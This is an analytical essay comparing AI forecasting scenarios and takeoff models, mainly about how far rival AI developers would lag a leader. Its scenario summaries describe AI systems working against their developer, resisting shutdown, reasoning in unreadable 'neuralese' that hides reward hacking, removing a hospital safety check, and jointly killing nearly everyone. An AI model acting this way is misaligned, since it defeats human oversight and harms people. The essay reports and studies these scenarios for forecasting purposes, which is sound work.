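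The result depends on the last step, from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, which Kokotajlo and Lifland knew least about. Their 80% interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million. The scenario completes this step in one month, while their median forecast took five and put superintelligence in April 2028. Under that forecast, a rival three months behind would have had its own superintelligent AI researcher for two months when OpenBrain reached superintelligence.

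The AI Futures Project also thought that AI might advance up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario's 2027. At a fifth of that speed, the takeoff would last almost four years, and a rival three months behind would reach each milestone before OpenBrain reached the next one. At five times that speed, the takeoff would last less than two months, and OpenBrain would have superintelligence before that rival had a superhuman coder.

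The rivals in the table have an unrealistic advantage because they reach each milestone with as many chips as OpenBrain had. Chips matter a great deal in the scenario. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human and thinks at about 50 times human speed. Together, the copies make algorithmic progress only 50 times faster, because OpenBrain doesn't have enough chips to test their ideas.

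### What the stolen weights are worth

In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China therefore has to choose when to act. Stealing Agent-1, OpenBrain's model from early 2026, would make DeepCent's research almost 50% faster. China waits for the next model, Agent-2, which can triple the speed of research, and steals its weights in February 2027.

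The theft takes less than two hours. The thieves use an insider's administrator access to obtain encryption keys, then copy the model in pieces from about 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic. OpenBrain's monitoring system detects the transfer too late. OpenBrain has reached level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation, and is working towards level 4. Level 3 is meant to stop the best criminal groups but not states, which take level 4 or 5 to stop.

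DeepCent makes up most of a six-month lag in one morning by stealing Agent-2, but then falls behind again. OpenBrain retrains Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy starts going out of date immediately. DeepCent also has half as much computing power as OpenBrain and needs about a month to run the model efficiently on its mixture of older chips. By August it is two months behind and progressing at about half OpenBrain's pace.

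DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's speed for half a year but ends up only two months behind, because OpenBrain keeps accelerating. If OpenBrain's multiplier rises smoothly between the dates in the first table, it completes about four years' worth of research from February to the end of July, and finishes the first two of those years by early June. A rival that has done half as much by the end of July is therefore less than two months behind. Without the theft, and with its old six-month lag, DeepCent would have been where OpenBrain was in February, with a multiplier of 3 instead of 10.

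Spies also help DeepCent. One tells Beijing about the design of OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, and its plans for Agent-4. In August 2027 the American government starts wiretapping OpenBrain's employees, catches the last spy, and tightens export controls on chips. From then on DeepCent has to train its own models, and by November it is three months behind.

This outcome is milder than the one Aschenbrenner feared. China steals a system slightly weaker than an automated researcher and remains behind, mainly because it has fewer chips. OpenBrain also takes few precautions until October, so caution doesn't slow it enough for DeepCent to overtake it.

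### A two-month lead and the two endings

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. The team wants to stop using Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build something more trustworthy. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide. Those who want to keep using Agent-4 argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is just two months behind. A longer pause would give up the lead unless the United States attacked Chinese data centres or quickly negotiated a treaty.

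AI 2027 then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. Slowing down gives DeepCent a chance to catch up, but DeepCent's lag is the same in both endings, so it does not determine the vote.

In AI 2027's race ending, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain by November. China's leader offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's executives tell the President there is no reason to stop while they are winning. Earlier in the scenario, an argument against pausing was that OpenBrain's two-month lead was too short to risk it.

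Even so, OpenBrain does not win outright. Its new model, Agent-5, is far ahead of DeepCent's best, but DeepCent's AI still has enough power to bargain because weapons take time to build and Agent-5 cares more about a safe route to power than a quick one. The United States and China both spend 2028 building robots and weapons. In 2029 the two AI systems agree on a joint successor, which serves the two systems' goals and eventually kills nearly everyone.

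In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which by then could speed up research 70-fold, and replaces it with Safer-1, which speeds it up 20-fold. OpenBrain's speedup was 25-fold in August, so a rival two months behind should reach 25-fold in October. Switching to the safer model therefore eliminates OpenBrain's lead almost immediately. By December, the two companies in AI 2027 are running similarly capable models.

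OpenBrain recovers by taking over its American competitors' chips. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five largest trailing companies. Their leaders accept this in return for a share in running the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, which takes it from twice DeepCent's computing power to five times as much. Before automation, talented researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, as DeepSeek's had done, but DeepCent can no longer do this once AI does all the research in both countries.

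By February 2028 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. The multiplier compares each company with its own human researchers using its own chips, so it leaves out the extra experiments that OpenBrain can run with five times as many chips. OpenBrain's real advantage is therefore probably larger than the gap between the multipliers. Some of that advantage comes from American cyberattacks, which are slowing China's progress by 40%.

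Aschenbrenner predicted a similar merger, but in AI 2027 it happens in the middle of the takeoff and restores OpenBrain's lost lead. By then the other companies have little left to lose. A company two months behind OpenBrain would still have a chance of coming first, so its leaders would probably demand much more before giving up their chips.

### The missing American rivals

American companies other than OpenBrain own half of the world's AI computing power in the scenario and do very little with it. In July 2027 they release weaker models and lobby for regulations to slow OpenBrain down, but the lobbying fails because the President sides with OpenBrain. After that, they no longer appear in the "race" ending, and they become part of OpenBrain in the "slowdown" ending.

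In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected to giving one company a lead of three months or more. The critic wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "largely within spitting distance of each other" and that OpenAI had already lost a clear lead. The critic expected the companies to stay close because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, and because spies steal secrets.

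A member of the *AI 2027* team replied that its wargames do treat the companies separately. Over the previous six months, they had come to think the race was closer than the scenario suggests, but they still considered a single leader a reasonable guess. If the companies were level only because OpenAI had faltered, regression to the mean would put one of them a couple of months ahead again within a few years.

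This defence works only if the industry normally has a clear leader, and OpenAI's early lead is weak evidence of that. If the critic is right about how knowledge spreads, we should expect a close race rather than a return to a longer lead. The reply also considerably weakens the original claim, since a couple of months is below the 3-to-9-month range. And a lead that returns "in a few years" could come too late if companies automate their research before then.

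The scenario's better argument for a dominant company is that the best models speed up the research of whoever has them, so a small lead in time can become a large lead in capability. This doesn't explain why one company would be months ahead to begin with.

### How the forecast has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. On quantifiable measures, AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted speed. An update in July 2026 raised this estimate to about 75%.

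The average covers a wide range of results. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard test of software repair by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The speedup of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted speed, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

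These percentages exclude the gap between companies, which the AI Futures Project graded separately in one sentence. It found the race closer than predicted, with "more like a 0-2 month lead" among the top American companies, but did not explain how it had measured this or say which company was ahead. One reader complained that it hadn't named the leader and doubted there was one, since different companies were ahead in different areas. The grading did not cover DeepCent's six-month lag, which the scenario places in mid-2026.

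In the scenario, OpenBrain never releases Agent-2, and it keeps Agent-3 to itself for months before selling a smaller version. The same reader also guessed that, in reality, customers were getting the best coding models about a month after the companies' own staff. If so, rivals have newer models to study and imitate than they do in the scenario.

A slower takeoff and a closer race both help rivals. If takeoff ran at 65% of the scenario's speed, a rival two months behind OpenBrain would trail by only about 40 days of scenario time. It would have a superintelligent AI researcher, or nearly have one, when OpenBrain reached superintelligence.

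A closer race would also change the committee's decision in October 2027. In the scenario, the nearest American company is about six months behind, so OpenBrain can pause for two months and keep its lead among American companies, and only DeepCent stands to gain. If another American company were one month behind, OpenBrain would also risk losing customers and staff. However, the government could order every American company to pause together, which it cannot do to DeepCent. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario by the same group, includes two such competitors, both only one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027.

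## The four-way race and AI 2040: rivals only a month or a few months apart

In Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are one month behind OpenBrain, and DeepCent is more than six months behind. In July the group published AI 2040, a plan for governments to keep developers close together. OpenBrain's small lead grows in Veld's scenario, but in AI 2040 an international agreement lets the followers catch up.

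Veld based the one-month lag on an assumption rather than a calculation. Several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026, and he assumed they still would be a year later. He kept AI 2027's dates to avoid changing too much at once, but he made Agent-4 resist being shut down, the American government react more competently, and alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) slightly easier. The closer race therefore can't explain everything that turns out differently.

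### Why a one-month lead grows

If OpenBrain's research runs at the same speeds as in AI 2027, a rival that stayed exactly one month behind would trail by three months of research at ordinary speed in early 2027, about a year and a half in August, and over four years in October.

The lag itself also grows in Veld's scenario, because the companies build their models differently. Most current reasoning models reason in text that people can read. OpenBrain is the first to adopt "neuralese", in which a model passes much richer information from one step of its thinking to the next without putting it into words. Neuralese is more efficient, but people can't read it. NeuroMorph quickly follows. Elaris experiments with neuralese and finds that it makes it harder to catch reward hacking, where a model earns high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. To protect its reputation for reliability,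 Elaris keeps its models' reasoning readable and tries to make that reasoning more efficient.

By summer Elaris is falling further behind, despite its advantage in computing power. Veld doesn't estimate how much readable reasoning slows Elaris, but even a moderate slowdown would add up. Suppose Elaris moved at three-quarters of OpenBrain's speed at every level of capability. Progress that took OpenBrain six months would take Elaris eight, and a lag of one month would become three. If readable reasoning caused almost no slowdown, Elaris could use its extra chips to take the lead. The order of the American companies therefore depends on a guess about the size of this slowdown.

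Safety work slows the followers as well. NeuroMorph sells a model that removes a safety check from a hospital network's medication software, and four patients die. The company withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. Suppose NeuroMorph would otherwise use about half of its chips to make models more capable. If the six percentage points separating it from OpenBrain came out of that half, this research would lose about an eighth of its chips. Over six months, that would delay NeuroMorph by less than a month. The delay is small for the added safety work, but it could nearly double a one-month lag.

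Elaris later recovers some ground with NeuroMorph's help. It uses NeuroMorph's research on reading the internal workings of models to train Elara-3, a neuralese model without the bad behaviour Elaris had seen before. Elaris's research speeds up at once. But in September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, the first superhuman AI researcher.

The two followers have been discussing a merger since the summer, because they fear that OpenBrain will reach superintelligence first. They agree to one in October, after a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's own researchers suspect Agent-4 of working against the company. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the combined company, which keeps Elara-3 as its only main model. The merger pools the two companies' chips and staff, which lets the combined company move faster from then on, but it does not immediately improve its best model or narrow the gap with OpenBrain.

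Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 both expected the government to bring companies together. Veld's followers combine on their own because neither expects to win alone. This makes a close race less stable than the initial lags suggest. Three companies a month apart can become two within a year, and the larger one might not include the leader.

### How theft reverses the order

DeepCent closes its original gap by stealing Agent-2, much as it does in AI 2027. In early October it also steals Agent-4, this time with inside help and without anyone at OpenBrain noticing.

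| Date in 2027 | What happens | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| January–April | DeepCent steals Agent-2 | DeepCent closes a gap of over six months |
| July–August | Elaris pays for readable reasoning, and NeuroMorph spends more on safety | OpenBrain's lead over both grows |
| Early October | DeepCent steals Agent-4, and Elaris and NeuroMorph merge | DeepCent has a copy of the leading model |
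| Late October | The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down | The United States gives up its most capable model |
| Early November | DeepCent has a model nearly as capable as Agent-4 | China leads for the first time |
| December | Elaris has most of OpenBrain's chips | The United States is narrowly ahead again |

The theft brings DeepCent level with OpenBrain. China then takes the lead only because the American government concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and shuts it down. AI 2027's slowdown ending includes a similar sacrifice, but DeepCent has no copy of Agent-4 in that ending and only draws level.

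DeepCent also stops running its copies of Agent-4, because it fears sabotage. By then its own model has learned enough from Agent-4 to be nearly as good. Aschenbrenner treated stolen weights and stolen methods as separate losses. Stealing an AI researcher gives the thief both the weights and the methods, because the model can explain how it was built. The thief keeps that knowledge after switching the model off.

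The American recovery takes about a month. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which then has more than 300,000 automated researchers improving Elara-3. Elaris overtakes DeepCent even though it devotes 20% of its computing power to alignment and control. As in AI 2027, the side with far more chips can be more careful and still win.

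Veld takes diffusion further in November, when Agent-4's weights appear on public websites. Over a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start running the model. They now have a model close to the frontier, but they still expect to fall behind the United States because it has far more computing power. By the end of the year, the countries with significant numbers of chips have signed a treaty that temporarily shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

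Kokotajlo commented that these events seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happened in the group's wargames. Veld expected a close race to have three main effects. Companies would be more reluctant to slow down, they would release powerful models sooner to raise money, and the world would contain a wider variety of AI systems, some better aligned than others. Earlier releases would also help competitors keep up.

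Veld gave little weight to the first effect because OpenBrain already spent only 3% of its computing power on alignment in AI 2027. The scenario is therefore weak evidence on whether a shorter lead would make a leader more reckless, since its leader was taking few precautions to begin with.

### A small lead that lasts "for some months"

*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) launched as *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The argument for the deal includes a forecast of what would happen without one. The group does not expect the winner of the race "to have much of a lead", but it warns that a tiny group of people, or one person, could control the world's only superintelligences "for some months".

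These two expectations are compatible because both describe the calendar lag. If one company builds superintelligence in June and the next does so in September, the first company leads by three months and is the only one with superintelligence during that time. That is a small lead by the standards of most industries, but it could be enough to transform the balance of power if an AI does years of research in those months.

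The group calls the lead small partly because it compares the lead with the time needed to make AI safe. In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the group estimates that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". A lead of a few months would therefore be too short to make superintelligence safe, but perhaps long enough to seize power with it. Aschenbrenner had reached a similar conclusion about a lead of two months.

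"Some months" is still hard to reconcile with the group's grading of AI 2027, which put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months in early 2026. Two companies that are three weeks apart and progress at the same rate will reach superintelligence three weeks apart. The winner can be the only company with superintelligence for several months only if the lag grows along the way, as it does for Elaris, or something stops the second company from finishing.

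The winner would also have to act before the others caught up. The AI Futures Project expects the superintelligences to offer their owners plans, some of which would amount to taking over the world. A plan that relied on persuasion or hacking might work within a few months, but one that required new factories and weapons, as in AI 2027's race ending, might not.

### How publication lets dozens of companies catch up

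To avoid the danger of a single winner, Plan A makes all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They then advance slowly together under a threat the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". As with nuclear deterrence, each side could destroy the other's AI chips.

A follower normally has to rediscover the leader's methods, infer them from a product or steal them. If the leader publishes its methods, followers can skip that step, but they still need time to put each method to use, say two months. If the leader's research runs at ten times the ordinary speed, that delay keeps followers 20 months of ordinary progress behind, compared with only two months if the leader works at the ordinary speed. Publication therefore keeps followers much closer to the leader if the leader also slows down.

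According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), Plan A has the United States and China make their agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. A company two or three years behind in 2035 would have five years to catch up using published methods while the leaders are paused.

Publication also gives a company less reason to push ahead, because its competitors immediately get whatever it discovers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) rely on this effect in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. One proposal would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety, since a company that used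 the project to improve its models would be giving its rivals the improvements. Only 5% of the company's computing power would remain for work it could keep secret.

Publishing research doesn't give anyone more chips, so companies with few of them could read about the best methods but not use them at full scale. Plan A strictly controls chips, mainly to prevent cheating. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips, and companies train models only in audited data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* adds that the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips. These checks matter more when research is public, because a secret project would start with the same methods as everyone else and need only hidden chips. When all the developers are level, even a small secret advance would put that project ahead.

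The bargain is easier for China to accept because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, China believes it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The United States would give up a lead that the plan treats as too short to be of much use for safety, along with an advantage in chips that may not last. In an earlier post, the AI Futures Project forecast that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, would still be struggling to catch up in 2027 and 2028, the years it then thought would be crucial, but by 2040 SMIC would have had another twelve years to do so.

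A reader of the launch post by Kokotajlo and colleagues doubted that dozens of private companies would remain. The reader argued that if politicians believed in superintelligence strongly enough to make a deal with China, they would hardly leave it in private hands. They could take over the companies, which might also be popular with voters. The race would then be between a few national projects. These projects could be just as close together as the companies, since the same research would be public, but far fewer people would control them.

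### Six months behind, twelve months to catch up

The agreement in Plan A comes before any serious domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, considers the opposite order, in which the United States slows its own companies first. Lifland and colleagues argue that China would slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to distill and less valuable secrets to steal. This is their answer to the obvious objection that China would overtake the American companies.

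Gan reports that the group puts the lag in this case at six months, and the catch-up time at 12 months if the leader stops. These figures come from a worked example in which the leader takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. They are judgements, though Gan has since fitted a formal model to them.

A follower six months behind would need a year to draw level once the leader stops. The leader covered the same ground in six months, so the follower would be moving at half the leader's speed. This is probably because the follower relies on copying the leader. A stopped leader produces nothing new to copy, and the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes.

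The size of this effect depends on where Chinese capabilities come from. In a LessWrong post, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, and ask instead how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If most of China's progress is its own, it would need only about six months to catch up if the United States stopped. If most of it comes from the United States, catching up could take more than 12 months.

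By the group's figures, the United States could stop for almost a year and stay ahead of China if all its leading companies stopped together.

Milder rules would reduce the lead more slowly. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. The group's modelling, which Lifland describes as highly uncertain, suggests that such a rule would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five. If China maintained its pace, a six-month American lead would be mostly gone by the time TED-AI arrived. If China also slowed down, the US would keep more of its lead.

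Amodei has also promised a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the takeoff would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second, TED-AI, by about four. A company that began one month ahead and was the only one to wait would therefore reach TED-AI at about the same time as its closest competitor. The delay to TED-AI is longer than 14 days because the wait recurs with each new model, and each delayed model also holds back the research that leads to the next.

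Lifland and colleagues suggested a longer wait, perhaps nine months. If a Chinese company were six months behind but used its newest models immediately, the AI doing its research would then be three months more advanced than the AI American companies could use for theirs, and the Americans would have to rely on having more chips.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for Forethought, thinks the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. More chips mean more automated researchers and more experiments, so the advantage should become more valuable as AI takes over the work. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies had equal shares of the American total, each would have only a little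 over twice as much computing power as a single Chinese project.

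## Takeoff models that follow a single developer

Scenario writers choose a time lag for each rival, but the best-known quantitative models of takeoff include no rivals and calculate frontier progress as if one developer led throughout. These models still imply how far behind an identical rival would be, because a rival that follows the same path after a lag is behind by the progress the leader made during that lag.

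### Davidson's largest training run

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built an early model of this kind. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power in a training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets all raise it.

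Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive work would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of it. Human effort alone would achieve that increase in eight years on a simple estimate and twelve on a more careful one. But AI also does a growing share of the research on software and chips, and expands the economy, which pays for larger training runs. This feedback cuts the time to five years. Allowing for uncertainty in every input gave a median time of about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years. Davidson expected superintelligence within another year.

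In a three-year takeoff, effective compute grows more than tenfold a year on average. A rival one year behind would therefore have less than a tenth of the leader's effective compute, compared with about a third if humans did all the research.

The model follows the world's largest training run, whoever runs it. In the fastest takeoffs, much of that run's growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. If one company does this, its rivals have fewer chips left. If several companies try it at once, they bid against each other and none of their runs can grow as fast. The model's result is the same in both cases. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson mentions in passing that if the leaders keep their best AI for research, other companies may specialise in selling AI to the rest of the economy.

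*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a similar account of AI development with a model of economic growth. Automation raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research, which lead to more automation. The model projects paths for the whole economy, including investment and growth. It has no competing companies, so its results are the same whether one company builds two data centres or two companies build one each.

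### The research equation

Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) simulates a developer's progress from the day it deploys ASARA, which they define as 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each as capable as that researcher and 30 times as fast. The simulation holds the developer's stock of chips fixed, and only its software improves.

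Write S for the level of software, N for the amount of thinking that goes into research, and K for the chips available for experiments. Without its scaling constants, Forethought's research equation is

dS/dt = R^λ · S^(1−β), where R = N^α · K^(1−α).

R is the total research input. The exponent α is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. The exponent λ is less than 1 because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Forethought's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β.

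Forethought counts software as having doubled when it has improved by as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would be worth. N is therefore proportional to S. With K fixed, the growth rate of software is

g = k · S^(λα − β),

where k is a constant. Better software speeds up research by adding researchers, which is the λα in the exponent, and slows it down by using up the easy ideas, which is the β. The returns to software research are the ratio of the two:

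r = λα / β.

Each doubling of software takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. At the median values, r is 1.2, and each doubling raises the growth rate by only about 3.5%.

Software can't improve forever, so Forethought makes r fall with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. Forethought puts that ceiling 6 to 16 years of ordinary AI progress away, a range based mostly on guesswork about how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain.

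### An identical rival on fixed hardware

Now add a rival that has the same chips and repeats the leader's path L months later. The gap between them in the logarithm of software efficiency is

gap(t) = ln S(t) − ln S(t − L),

and it changes at the rate g(t) − g(t − L), the leader's growth rate now minus its growth rate L months ago. Once both developers have automated their research, the result depends only on r. If r is above 1, the leader's growth rate is rising and the gap grows. If r is exactly 1, the gap stays constant. If r is below 1, the gap shrinks, even though the leader may still be progressing many times faster than before automation.

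The next table shows this for a rival four months behind. Except for r, it uses Forethought's medians: software doubles every three months before automation, automation immediately makes progress eight times faster, and the ceiling is 11 years of progress away. The gaps are in months of ordinary software progress.

| Months since the leader automated | r stays at 0.6 | r stays at 1 | r stays at 1.2 | r starts at 1.2 and falls towards the ceiling |
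|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 32 | 40 | 37 |
| 8 | 10 | 32 | 76 | 40 |
| 12 | 7 | 32 | Unlimited | 27 |

The gap grows in every column during the first four months because the leader has its eightfold speedup and the rival doesn't yet. The value of r matters only after that. If r is 0.6, the gap halves in the next four months and is back to its original size after 21 months. If r stays at 1.2, the equation gives infinitely good software within 11 months, so the model needs a ceiling.

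The last column is the closest to Forethought's median case. The leader's pace rises by about 30% in the first five months, until r falls to 1, and then drops. About seven months after the leader automates, the gap peaks at a little over 40 months of software progress, then narrows. So the leader's advantage on fixed hardware is temporary, even when r starts above 1. It could still matter a great deal, because several of the scenarios depend on what a leader does within a few months.

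### What a four-month lag could be worth

Forethought ran its model many times with different values for each input. It estimated about a 60% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 40% chance that it does so within four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% within one year and 10% within four months. These figures count progress from all sources, and software normally supplies half of it, so making three years of progress through software alone takes six years' worth of ordinary software research.

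The four-month figures can be read as gaps between developers. An identical rival four months behind has about a 40% chance of trailing by three or more years of ordinary progress at some point, and about a 10% chance of trailing by ten or more. For a rival a year behind, the chances are 60% and 20%. Four months is a realistic lag because the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites about that figure for Chinese developers, though it notes that the figure may be too low.

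The gap is slightly more likely than not to stay below three years. In the median case above, it peaks at about 1.7 years of total progress. An identical rival one month behind, like the closest American companies in Veld's scenario, would trail by about five months.

Forethought also illustrates what a large gap would mean, using six years of progress, which would multiply effective compute by a million. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates that this could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. If the leader made that much progress in four months, a rival four months behind would have the 30,000 expert-level researchers when the leader had the 30 million superintelligent ones.

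In the variant where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in four months doubles to 24%. But Forethought also used higher values of r and a more distant ceiling for this variant, so the gradual start may not explain the increase.

The model leaves out the possibility that automated researchers find a completely new approach to AI, which could make progress faster than any of these figures. The assumption of an identical rival would then be weakest, because a rival four months behind might not find the same approach four months later.

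### The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler version

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, treats coding and research taste separately. It starts from forecasts of the leading company's chips and human staff. Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, and progress depends on the number of experiments multiplied by the quality of the researchers' taste. Better algorithms and more chips raise effective compute, which improves both coding and taste. The model outputs a date for each milestone from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

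Extra coders eventually stop helping much, because the company has too few chips to run more experiments. Better taste keeps helping, since it makes each experiment more valuable. If m is the number of times the value of taste doubles when effective compute doubles, the growth rate of software on fixed chips becomes

g = k · S^(m − β).

This has the same form as Forethought's equation, with m in place of λα. An identical rival therefore falls further behind if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With the parameters Eli Lifland chose in December 2025, this happened in 38% of simulations. In the median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, so the gap would shrink.

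Lifland has since raised his estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves and of how much the best researchers' taste is worth, which makes a growing gap more likely. The takeoff model now also includes the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can use better algorithms. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that this makes takeoff somewhat slower, which makes a growing gap less likely.

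The same update includes a simpler way to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coders at the leading companies twice as fast, that the part of this speedup above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The starting figure is uncertain. One trial measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported four times.

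The forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude the shutdowns and safety pauses that let rivals catch up in AI 2027 and in Veld's scenario. They also treat the frontier as one developer, although the data come from several. When the AI Futures Project updated the model in early 2026, it added results from Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to a single trend. The model's "leader" is therefore a composite of close rivals, and it advances whenever any of them does.

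Thomas Kwa of the evaluation group METR thought the model was too complicated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which he wrote in February 2026, has 8 parameters instead of 33. One of the parameters he dropped could by itself move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With H for human researchers and f for the share of research tasks that AI can do, Kwa's equation is

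dS/dt = (H / (1 − f))^α · K^ζ · S^(1−β).

People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so they spend more time on each of those tasks as f rises. As effective compute grows, f approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the median simulation, it passes 99% in 2032.

At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. Kwa gives labour a low exponent, between about 0.1 and 0.35, so research goes 1.6 to 5 times faster than it would without AI, given the same people and chips. Software efficiency improves quickly in his simulations, but its growth rate falls over time. An identical rival that stays a fixed time behind would therefore slowly close the gap in efficiency. Kwa warns that the model is meant to predict when automation arrives, not what follows, because it leaves out superhuman taste, which could make takeoff much faster.

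| Model | Main inputs | Feedback loop | Main result | Treatment of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Algorithms, chip prices, spending | AI speeds up software and chip research and enlarges budgets | About three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | One largest training run |
| GATE (2025) | Computing power, investment | Automation raises output, which pays for more AI | Paths for the whole economy | None |
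| Forethought (2025) | AI labour, fixed chips | Better software supplies more AI researchers | About a 60% chance of three years' progress in one | One developer |
| AI Futures Model (2025–26) | The leading company's chips and staff | AI improves coding, then research taste | Dates from Automated Coder to superintelligence | One leading company |
| METR (2026) | Human labour, chips | AI frees people to work on the remaining tasks | 99% automation in 2032 | One frontier |

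### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether AI research is already accelerating itself. They multiplied three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even with a fixed supply of people and chips. This is the same kind of test as r > 1, so it also determines whether the gap between otherwise identical developers would grow.

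Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported working four times as fast with AI after a gain of 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their speedup, so the true figure may be lower.

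On these numbers, the loop is about 60% as strong as it would have to be, so if every company's chips and staff stopped growing today, identical companies would move closer together. But the effect seems to be getting stronger. A gain of 15% per point means research productivity doubles every five points. The AI Futures Project says the index is now rising by about 15 points a year, so productivity would have to double about every four months.

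Cunningham and colleagues say little about rivals, but they warn that a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in capability and power. Their equations also suggest two ways this might not produce a runaway lead.

The acceleration could be narrow. AI may get very good at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as making code run faster, but improve less at everything else. A leader would then have much better algorithms than its rivals but a smaller advantage in science, business or war.

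The speedup could also be brief. A training method might have two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. Once that part needs almost no resources, the other accounts for nearly all the resources used, and progress slows. An identical rival would go through the same speedup a few months later and close most of the gap.

### The dispute over chips

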